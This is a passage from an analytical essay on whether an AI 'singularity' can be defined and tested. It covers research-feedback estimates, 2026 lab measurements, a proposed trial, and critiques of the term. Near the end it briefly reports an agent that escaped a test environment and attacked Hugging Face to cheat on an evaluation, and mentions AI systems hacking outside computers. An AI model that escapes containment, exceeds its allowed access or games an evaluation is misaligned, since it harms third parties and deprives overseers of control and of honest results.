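| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 4.4 months | 2.7 months | 4 days |

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. If nothing else limited it, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years at r = 1.2, or about two and a half years at r = 3.6. When r is below 1, progress continues but slows.

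The lowest and highest values in the table are the ends of the range in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up paper from Forethought with a central estimate of 1.2. The paper adds guesses about how much research would speed up when AI first took it over and how far software is from its limits. It concludes that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and has about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years' worth in the same time. Both Forethought papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence about r.

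Cunningham and colleagues estimate the same return by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. They assume that efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments all triple every year, which gives an r of exactly 1. They also list estimates that count every stage of training, in which efficiency grows 3.5 or 10 times a year. If research effort still triples, those estimates give an r of 1.1 or 2.1. But research effort may be growing faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, r is below 1. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending, on which Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data.

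### Partial automation

The simple rule about r applies once AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by less than double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, which is r;
- the gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability;
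- the points of capability that come from better software.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points. With r at 1, each point must raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. They estimate the actual figure at around 9% since the arrival of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Multiplying 6.5 by 9% gives about 0.6, below the required 1, so they conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

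This is close to what a checkable definition needs, because it has a quantity, a threshold and a current reading. But the model gives opposite results for 2026 depending on which published estimate of software progress one uses. If r is 2.1 and the other numbers stay the same, each point needs to add only about 7%, so 9% would be more than enough.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a similar threshold, based on a reproduction number like the one in epidemiology. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. When it is below 1, the effects of each improvement die away. Burtsev shows that the pace of progress is a poor guide to this number. More money, chips and staff can produce rapid progress while the number is below 1, and when it first passes 1, the change may be too small to see. A period above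 1 can also end when research gets harder.

In this model, the time between an improvement and its use in the next system limits how fast progress can grow. If that takes six months and the reproduction number is 2, the extra progress can't double faster than every six months, however many chips a company has. The reproduction number also depends on whether laboratories are measured separately or together. For example, two laboratories might copy each other, so that each improvement leads to 0.6 further improvements in the laboratory that made it and 0.6 in the other. The reproduction number would then be 0.6 for each laboratory alone, which is below 1, but 1.2 for the two together.

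### Scarce computing power for experiments

Critics of the idea of a software explosion object that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a project takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments, even infinitely fast thinking can only halve the total time.

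Advocates reply that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. The dispute is about how easily thinking can replace computing, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from leading laboratories' staff and computing costs. In one version of their calculation, thinking replaced computing easily. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the largest models, thinking hardly replaced computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

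Bottlenecks can also arise within the software. Suppose training involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a thousand times as efficient, training still needs just over half the original computing power. Someone who measured only the improving process would see a sharp acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, so a few successively shorter doubling times would not show that the feedback loop will last.

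### Looking for acceleration in the economy

Economists studied growth singularities before laboratories published figures about their own research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two types of singularity. In a Type I singularity, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II singularity, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

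A small model shows how Type I could happen. In this model, machines do all the work, people invest a fifth of what the machines produce, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. If each unit of machinery produces 0.4 units of output a year, the stock of machines grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If technology doubles the output per unit, the stock grows by 11% a year, and after another doubling, by 27%. Steady technical progress is enough to keep raising the growth rate forever. Type II becomes possible if the machines also produce the ideas that improve technology. Aghion and his colleagues stress that neither type need happen if some essential tasks cannot be automated, because those tasks hold back the rest of the economy.

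In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity, mainly in American data from the decades after the Second World War. He considered two routes. Consumers might shift their spending towards information goods, where productivity rises fastest, and so raise the growth of the whole economy. Or computers and software might replace workers so easily that the owners of capital receive an ever larger share of national income. Each route should produce trends in public statistics, including faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a growing share of information technology in the capital stock.

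Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth, for example, had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that the singularity would be many decades away if the trends continued.

Nordhaus's tests are easy to repeat because government statisticians, who have no stake in the answer, publish the data every year. More recent evidence supports his results. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

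A feedback loop inside AI laboratories might not show up in national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI might therefore improve at an accelerating rate in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and parts of mathematics, while the rest of the economy changes slowly. In that case, the singularity could be under way by a definition based on AI research but not by one based on economic growth.

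### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad gives several reasons to think such acceleration would not last, one of which is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The figures for chips show diminishing returns, but diminishing returns make progress fade only when r is below 1. While the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, the density of chips doubled about 20 times, which gives an r of roughly 5. If research effort had grown in proportion to chip density, progress would have accelerated. But the r for chips is weak evidence about the r for AI software, because chipmakers also spent more and more on factories and equipment, and an AI working with a fixed stock of chips would not have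 that help.

Thorstad also argues that improvement stalls at whichever part is hardest to improve. This is a more general form of the objection about computing power, and advocates have no good answer to it yet because the estimates of substitution are inconclusive. They have a better answer to his point about physical limits, such as transistors that are already only a few atoms across in places, because a software loop doesn't need smaller transistors. The Forethought follow-up puts the possible improvement in software at somewhere between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its own limits, though this is a guess about programs that nobody has written. Even the low end would allow about 20 doublings, which would count as sustained growth on most readings of Thorstad's own definition.

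### What laboratories measured in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports on the company's own research, including how much its staff use coding agents and how many experiments they run. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

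These rates measure how much work agents complete, not how much they speed up research. If the successes took no human time and the failures wasted none, agents that finished 46% of the work would let people get through it at most 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). Research would speed up by that much only if nothing else, such as the supply of chips, held it back. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development. Spending on agents measures the effort put into research, not its results.

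Estimates of the overall speed-up vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list two that rely on people's own judgement. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while a document about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview gives roughly 4 times. Another report found that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but AI can write a lot of code that adds little to research. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised the staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that researchers had previously found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

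An experiment avoids the problem of self-report. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study compares two AI models on a single task, it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, or how much faster a whole laboratory becomes. But repeating such an experiment with each new model would measure the link between an AI's capability and the research done with it, which Cunningham and colleagues consider the hardest link to estimate.

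*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can make better use of scarce computing power. In each of eight research tasks, the model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on one chip. An example task is to select 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words) from a pool ten times that size in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts text as well as possible. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

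A model has a compute multiplier of 2 if it reaches a score with 20 hours of computing when an expert needed 40. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. On its own, this speedup looks like the acceleration that an intelligence explosion requires.

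The same runs show no significant acceleration on another scale. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores, regardless of how much computing the models had used, and found that these doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both scales are reasonable, so anyone claiming acceleration has to specify one beforehand.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by how original they were. None of these, and none of the human experts' submissions, had a structural component that was missing from the published literature, so the tasks may not require invention. The benchmark also gives researchers their problems, so it doesn't test whether they can pick good ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn concealed the scoring method in four tasks, the compute multipliers of two models fell by half or more, but with so few tasks the drop could have been chance.

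A rising multiplier doesn't show whether models choose experiments better because AI helped to build them or because their developers had more staff and chips. Jaffe and Sherburn instead calculate what the trend would mean if it carried over to leading laboratories. When they add the trend to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the share of simulations in which better research judgement alone makes progress accelerate rises from 51% to 88%. When they add it to Cunningham and colleagues' condition, acceleration becomes self-sustaining for most plausible values if AI runs the whole laboratory, but for far fewer if a third of research spending still goes to people.

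Outsiders have found it hard to get a complete picture of this feedback loop. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In September, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. Much of the evidence was also open to several interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

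### A complete specification

The 2026 measurements can't distinguish a self-sustaining loop from fast progress with other causes, because staff, chips and AI all improved together. A trial could distinguish them by holding everything except the AI constant. The trial specified below is this report's own illustration. The claim is that at least one AI research programme will pass this trial.

| Part | Specification |
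|---|---|
| Quantity | The computing power needed to train a model that reaches a fixed score on a varied, sealed set of tasks. The score is one that the programme's chips can reach in a month of training at the start. |
| Scale | The number of times this amount halves, and the days that each halving takes. |
| Threshold | Ten halvings, or about a thousandfold in all, with the tenth taking at most half as long as the first. |
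| Time window | The trial starts by the end of 2028. Only halvings completed by the end of 2034 count. |
| Cause | AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and each improved system takes over from the last. A twin programme has the same chips and the same first AI system, but never replaces the system that does its research. When the upgrading programme completes its tenth halving, the twin must have completed no more than five. |
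| Judge | An advocate and a sceptic each name one person, and these two choose a third. The three keep the tasks secret, see all records, retrain a sample of the models and may publish whatever their verdict depends on. |
| Failure | At least one trial starts on time, but none meets both the threshold and the condition about the twin by the closing date. If no trial starts on time, the claim is void. |

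The threshold corresponds to an r of about 1.13. If the first halving took nine months, a programme exactly at the threshold would need nearly five and a half years for all ten halvings, which just fits into the window. Steady exponential progress would fail, since the tenth halving would take as long as the first. The judges have the right to publish because of METR's experience at Anthropic, but that right might lead a company that wanted to protect its methods to refuse to take part.

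A trivial program could not pass. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, can compile itself and may run faster as a result, but compiling itself again produces the same program. A script that tries training settings one after another would find some savings and then find no more. Jaffe and Sherburn saw older models do much the same, mostly adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

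The most dangerous trick is a version of Block's look-up table. A company could store hundreds of secret improvements in its first AI system, which would then release them faster and faster. The twin starts with the same system and the same store, so it would improve just as quickly, and the programme would fail the condition about the cause. The company could still cheat by secretly giving ideas to the upgraded systems alone, so the judges need to see all the records.

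Passing the trial would be a remarkable scientific result, but it might not deserve the name "singularity". In Cunningham and colleagues' model, making software a thousand times as efficient improves AI capabilities as much as using a thousand times as much computing power. Developers have increased the computing power they use for training four- to fivefold every year since 2010, or about a thousandfold every four to five years, and none of those thousandfold increases caused a break in history.

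An advocate would say that the gains after the trial are what matter. At the same rate of acceleration, another thousandfold gain would take two and a half years, and the one after that 14 months. The trial can't show that this would happen, since the loop could reach a limit at the eleventh halving. It also wouldn't show that better software led to better medicine, cheaper energy or machines that people can't control, so Thorstad's break in history would need a separate test.

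The specification could also miss a real explosion. Laboratories use AI, staff and ever more computing power together, rather than a fixed set of chips and no people, and they copy one another's ideas. If that combination transformed the world by 2034 and nobody had run the trial, the claim would be void.

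## The singularity as myth, and the case for dropping the word

Few people who talk about the singularity have such a specification in mind, and some critics think nobody could write one because the singularity is a myth. Critics who call it a myth make three accusations, each of which has to be proved separately: some mean that the idea has the shape of a religious story, some that people believe it on faith, and some that it has no content anyone could check.

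### The rapture of the nerds

A character in Ken MacLeod's late-1990s science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division* dismisses the singularity as a "rapture of the nerds", a reference to some Christians' belief that God will take believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The phrase caught on, and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used it as the title of a comic novel. Eden reports that critics who mock the idea of superintelligence by 2045 treat it as one more apocalyptic fantasy, descended from mysticism, cults and fiction.

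The religion scholar Robert Geraci took the comparison more seriously in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, which compares the writings of Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, he found people who feel out of place in the present world, expect a perfect new one, and hope to live there in purified bodies. Kurzweil fits this pattern well. He sees the present world as full of disease and death, and expects a new one around 2045 in which people's bodies are partly software. Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine fits badly, because it contains no new bodies and offers no salvation unless the machine is docile.

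A theory can look religious and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it reminded them of Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation, left over from the early universe, coming from every part of the sky, and most physicists then accepted that the universe began hot.

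A religious prediction can also be easy to check. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not appear, some of them decided that the date had been right but that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody on Earth could see it. The revised belief could not be checked, although it was no more religious than the original.

Because of the resemblance to religion, the number of people who now expect a singularity is poor evidence that one is coming. People have expected the end of the world for thousands of years, whatever the facts. Good's and Chalmers's arguments don't rely on how many people expect a singularity.

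Eden similarly complains that critics attack the plots of blockbuster films and sometimes attribute them to researchers who have gone out of their way to reject them. The researchers mostly worry about machines that are indifferent to people, rather than the hateful machines in the films. Eden refutes the premise of *The Matrix* by pointing out that a human body generates only about as much electricity as a potato and costs much more to farm. This objection doesn't affect Good's argument, which doesn't involve farming people.

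### Belief without evidence

The 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses* had a part for critics, and its editors printed a short rebuttal after every essay. One chapter, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", is by Alexander Bringsjord, Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord, who had earlier proposed to define AI by test scores. Fideists hold a belief on faith and don't think it needs support from reason.

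Bringsjord and his co-authors considered events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time. The standard examples in Western philosophy are the miracles of Christianity. A believer in such an event could support the belief with a rational argument or with observations. Bringsjord and his co-authors concluded that believers in an intelligence explosion had neither, and were therefore fideists. They criticized the believers without concluding that the explosion would never happen, and their criticism would hold even if it did.

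An asteroid strike in 2150 would also be weighty, unseen and distant, but an astronomer who predicted one from a measured orbit would not be relying on faith. The accusation depends on what evidence people have, and that can change. In 2012 nobody had measured how much AI research an AI system could do. By the end of 2026 laboratories had published success rates for such work, and economists had estimated how close the feedback loop was to sustaining itself. Someone who expects an explosion because of those figures may be mistaken but is not a fideist. The term does fit anyone who would expect an explosion whatever the figures were, or who is sure that no figures could ever support it.

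Some people expect to survive death as programs, a hope the philosopher Diane Proudfoot discusses in her chapter "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" If engineers copied a brain into software, psychologists could test whether the copy had the dead person's memories and habits. But if the engineers made two copies, both would pass. The copies would soon lead separate lives, so they couldn't both be the one person who died, and no test of memory or character would pick out the right one. Observers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the person had survived.

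This is a serious gap in Kurzweil's version, in which people become superintelligent by merging with machines. It doesn't affect a claim about how fast AI systems improve their successors, because that claim doesn't depend on a person surviving such a merger.

### Urban legends

In 2015 the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote an essay for the website Edge called "The Singularity—An Urban Legend?" He thought the idea spread the way urban legends do, because it sounds just about possible in principle and has a pleasantly scary ending, with robots in charge.

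Urban legends can be checked. Anyone who hears that alligators live in the sewers of New York can send somebody to look. Dennett objected that the singularity distracted people from a nearer danger, that they would hand authority to machines too clueless to deserve it. He didn't claim that the singularity was empty or impossible. One can agree with him about the danger and still want to know whether machines are becoming more competent.

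The charge that the singularity has no content needs a different argument. DeBoer argued that nobody has supplied criteria, which is largely true of popular usage but not of every author. A more ambitious argument is that no reading of the word can help the people who use it.

### A choice of three bad options

In 2023 a philosopher set out this argument as a trilemma, which leaves an opponent with three options, all of them bad. The opponents are singularitarians, who believe that a singularity will probably happen soon and that people should act now to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. The argument has four premises:

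1. The concept of a technological singularity has a literal sense, has a metaphorical sense, or is nonsensical.
2. If it has a literal sense, the singularity is a mathematical artefact that shows up in theory but probably never in nature.
3. If it has a metaphorical sense, the data underdetermine the singularity hypothesis, meaning that they fit a rival hypothesis as well.
4. If it is nonsensical, the singularitarians' two beliefs are meaningless.

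So the singularity is an artefact, an underdetermined hypothesis or nonsense. The philosopher infers that eliminativism is the right attitude, meaning that researchers should give up the concept, stop trying to define it and work on real problems.

The first premise does not cover the many words that began as metaphors and now have exact meanings. Security engineers, for example, define a computer virus as a program that inserts copies of itself into other programs, and they can check whether a given program does so. "Virus" in this sense is not a term of biology, a loose comparison, or nonsense. "Singularity" could acquire an exact meaning in the same way, if its users agreed on one.

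### The literal reading

The philosopher's examples of literal singularities include water going down a drain. In a simple formula, the water's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. If it moves at 10 centimetres per second at a distance of 10 centimetres, it should move at 1 metre per second at 1 centimetre, and infinitely fast at the centre. Real water never does this; the formula leaves out friction, among other things.

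Chalmers also accepted that machines can't become infinitely fast or intelligent, but argued that they might still far exceed human levels in a short time. The philosopher criticizing him calls this reading quasi-literal and replies that Chalmers either means infinity, which will never come, or is speaking metaphorically and has to address the third premise.

The claim that water will move faster than 1 metre per second near the drain is finite and literal, and anyone with a camera and a ruler can check it. The claim that "machines will design chips a thousand times as fast as people do" is also finite and literal. Chalmers's reading is finite too, so the second premise doesn't apply to it. But his reading needs a finite threshold, and nobody can measure the one he chose.

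### The metaphorical reading

On the metaphorical reading, the singularity is a technological event or phase that will radically change civilization, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century. The philosopher takes the main argument for it from Eden and colleagues, who argue that technological progress has long been accelerating, that it will probably keep accelerating for at least several more decades, and that if it does, it will transform human bodies, minds and societies.

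The same history also fits an S-shaped curve, which levels off. This is a fair objection to anyone whose only argument is an extended trend line. But it assumes that the singularity hypothesis means something, since data can't fit a meaningless claim as well as they fit a rival hypothesis. The two curves also eventually diverge, so if the data so far fit both, that is a reason to wait for more data rather than drop the concept.

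The philosopher goes further and says that the hypothesis is probably false because technology, like animal populations, follows a natural law of logistic growth. Later data have contradicted some of the S-curves that forecasters fitted, but the philosopher blames the fitting software, the forecaster's choices or the quality of the data, and never the law. Since no failed forecast can then count against the law, it has the same defect that critics find in the singularity.

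Even if the law holds, the height of the ceiling is what matters. Suppose machines begin by designing chips as fast as human engineers and at first double their speed every year, but can never exceed a million times the human speed. On a logistic curve, they would reach half that ceiling after about 20 years. Growth would by then have begun to slow, in line with the law, but the machines would be designing chips 500,000 times as fast as human engineers.

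In the 2012 book, Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti raised a further objection, which they called the slowdown hypothesis. They measured an AI system's distance from full intelligence by adding up its shortfalls on known mental processes. Suppose five processes are known and the system scores 0.8 out of 1 on each. Its total shortfall is 5 × 0.2, or 1. If researchers then discover two more processes that intelligence requires, and the system scores 0.1 on both, the shortfall rises to 2.8, although the system hasn't got any worse. Nobody has a complete list of processes, and each new one needs its own research and may interact with all the others.

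This is a good reason to distrust charts that approach 100%. Plebe and Perconti's hypothesis has held up less well as a forecast. They assumed that every process would need its own line of research, but developers have since improved many abilities at once by training one model on more data. Still, evidence can count for or against their hypothesis about the pace of progress, so the debate is meaningful and either side can be wrong.

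The third premise also addresses only one argument for a singularity. The philosopher finds it hard to imagine another that could be as influential as the argument from acceleration. Good's argument is an obvious candidate, and the philosopher quotes it in full when discussing the literal reading. Good's argument depends on a feedback loop in the design of machines, and it would work just as well if technology had never accelerated.

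### The nonsense reading

If the concept is nonsensical, the singularitarians' beliefs are meaningless. The philosopher argues that it is nonsensical because nobody has defined it well and its users may only be yearning for transcendence. The philosopher also cites Karl Popper to argue that such beliefs are unfalsifiable and therefore pseudoscientific.

Popper used falsifiability to separate scientific statements from other kinds, and he accepted that unfalsifiable statements could have meaning. Everyone understands "Somewhere in the universe there is a planet made of gold", but no search could refute it, because there would always be somewhere left to look. "A singularity will happen one day" is also unfalsifiable, but its author could fix that by adding a threshold and a date, which would not be enough to repair a meaningless sentence.

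The philosopher concedes that machines may reach superhuman intelligence even if all talk of a singularity is nonsense, and that people can still plan for the effects of AI. A laboratory that followed the advice to drop the word would therefore still have all the same questions to answer.

Giving up the concept also doesn't follow from the trilemma's conclusion, because the three options call for different responses:

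| If the singularity is | A sensible response |
|---|---|
| A mathematical artefact | Stop expecting infinity, and look for what the formula leaves out |
| An underdetermined hypothesis | Collect data that could separate it from its rival |
| Nonsense | Drop it |

Recommending eliminativism in all three cases requires another premise, such as that the word does more harm than good. A precedent in medicine is Germund Hesslow's 1993 argument that doctors don't need a general concept of disease, which didn't require him to show that "disease" was meaningless. He argued that when doctors decide whether to treat someone, they need to know what is wrong with the patient and whether treatment would help, and it makes no difference whether the condition counts as a disease.

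A similar case against "singularity" would be stronger than the trilemma. Anyone who wants to discuss a feedback loop in AI research, superhuman machines or the limits of forecasting can name it directly. The word "singularity" adds no information, and it lets people switch between them without noticing.

### Hanson and Humpty Dumpty

One way to keep the word is to widen its meaning. In *Economics of the Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Hanson used it for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends that is followed by uneven and very rapid change. In this sense there have been several singularities, including the beginnings of farming and industry, and machines may bring the next one.

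The 2023 philosopher compares Hanson's use of "singularity" to Humpty Dumpty's use of "glory" in *Through the Looking-Glass*. When Alice doesn't understand the remark "There's glory for you", Humpty Dumpty explains that by "glory" he means "a nice knock-down argument", and that words mean whatever he chooses. The philosopher asks why Hanson doesn't just write "an overwhelming departure from prior trends".

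The comparison is a little unfair, because Hanson explained his meaning to his readers, while Alice had to ask. Scientists often give ordinary words new meanings, as physicists did with "work". Hanson's sense is also fairly easy to check, because he expected the next transition to make the world economy double in weeks instead of years, and economists would notice growth that fast.

But the objection points to a real problem. Readers who learn that Hanson expects a singularity will probably think of Vinge's or Kurzweil's, and may assume he means everything those writers attached to the word. A private definition does no harm when everyone knows it, but when a speaker gives no definition, listeners have to choose one, as they did in 2026.

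### A singularity that happens bit by bit

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the take-off had started. He also listed much that had not changed: people still died of disease, and few talked to AI all day. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

He gave no threshold that anyone had passed. The closest he came to a criterion was self-improvement. He noted that people were using AI tools to build better AI and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that it wasn't the same as a system that rewrites its own code without help. He also mentioned scientists who said that AI had made them two or three times as productive. He didn't say how far either development had to go before it counted.

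Altman did make some predictions with dates. He thought systems able to produce novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots able to do tasks in the real world perhaps in 2027. The first has come true, since AI models solved open problems in mathematics that year. But he didn't make his announcement depend on that prediction. If 2026 had brought no new insights, he could still have said the take-off had started in 2025.

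The essay describes progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponential curves do look that way. If a quantity doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times as large in ten years and was 1/1,024 as large ten years ago, whichever year one starts from. No point on the curve is special, so the curve can't show that somebody has just crossed a horizon. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same observation in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* and concludes that feeling we are at a critical point is very bad evidence that we are. He thinks people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight.

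Comparing the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, suggests why nobody has noticed a change. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom says that someone falling into a black hole can cross the horizon while everything seems the same as before. This is true for a large enough black hole, but physicists can calculate where the horizon is. It lies about 3 kilometres from the centre of a black hole with the mass of the Sun, and twice as far out if the mass is double. A traveller who felt nothing could still work out the moment of crossing. Altman has no such formula for the singularity, so a crossing that nobody can feel can't be checked, just as nobody could check the event that Miller's followers said had happened in heaven.

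### Musk's announcements

Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, announced the singularity several times in 2026. Electrek (2026) quotes two statements from early in the year: "we have entered the Singularity" and "2026 is the year of the Singularity".

Musk came closest to a definition in a podcast that LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January. He described the singularity as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, and compared it to an event horizon because it is a point of no return. This gives three conditions. Exponential growth is easy to find in computing, where it has gone on for decades. Surpassing human intelligence requires a measure, and he offered none. Testing whether the moment is irreversible would require trying to reverse it. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, says that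 people could switch AI off and don't do so mainly out of greed. If so, a return is possible but unlikely, and Musk didn't say whether by "irreversible" he meant that a return would be impossible or only unlikely.

At the end of January, Musk called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "the very early stages of the singularity". According to Fortune (2026), the agents there swapped advice on automating Android phones, one complained about its human, and another claimed to have a sister. That claim is no better as evidence than the chatbot Eugene Goostman's claims about his grandfather. Musk added, correctly, that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly one twenty-thousandth of a billionth of the Sun's output. Energy use would make a good scale because it has a unit and a true zero, but Musk set no threshold on it.

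In late July, Musk wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that "We are in the Singularity" (quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). Live Science reports that he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. These events are real and striking, but being superhuman at many things can't by itself be the criterion for the singularity, since computers have been superhuman at many things for decades.

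Electrek also lists Musk's earlier forecasts. In 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, and when that year ended he moved the date to 2026. A critic can't add "We have entered the Singularity" to the list because, unlike the forecast for 2025, it has no date on which it could fail.

### One remark and five definitions

Altman returned to the subject on the *Relentless* podcast, where he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that he had been waiting for this his whole life. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) dates the remark to 25 July. None of the widely quoted sentences contains a criterion for the singularity.

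Reporters explained the word to their readers in different ways. Zahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines it as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) defines it as the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* begins with the films *Transcendence* and *Ex Machina*, and defines it as the point at which AI outpaces human intelligence and becomes difficult to control. Live Science calls it a threshold beyond which people can't predict how the technology will advance, and Axios calls it the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution.

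ABC's and Axios's definitions are similar, but a reader checking the others would have to look at quite different things. Some of the definitions are also very easy to satisfy, since even a pocket calculator is better than people at generating one kind of result.

The experts reporters consulted often weren't disagreeing about facts. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, told the Jerusalem Post that the singularity might have arrived, because AI models could solve mathematical problems that people can't. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech, denied that it had, but he was talking about control. Days before the podcast came out, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat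 on an evaluation.

Jackson's criterion has two parts: the AI must escape and get out of control, and it must set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. He accepted that the agent had crossed a boundary but said that the second part "didn't happen at all", since the agent was working on a task that people had given it and OpenAI could shut it down. His test gives a clear result, but that result has no bearing on Romano's criterion, because a model could solve every open problem in mathematics without setting any goals of its own.

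### The sceptics' criteria

Marcus complained that none of the announcers had defined the term, and subtitled his post "Not that anyone even knows what that means." He also wrote that the singularity hadn't been reached under any meaning of the term. These statements are compatible, because if a claim is false under every meaning of a word, we can reject it without knowing which meaning the speaker intended.

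He therefore tried several meanings. The age of abundance that Musk promises hadn't come. Technology wasn't growing beyond human control, because a person at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a physical firewall would have stopped the attack. People hadn't merged with AI through brain implants, they could still see some way into the future, and no machine could do everything that the best experts can. To test this last meaning, he used ten tasks from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage and counted at most two that AI could do. According to Live Science, the ten include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. People could disagree about whether solving an open mathematical problem is enough to count as a Nobel-calibre discovery, so that task needs a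 judge.

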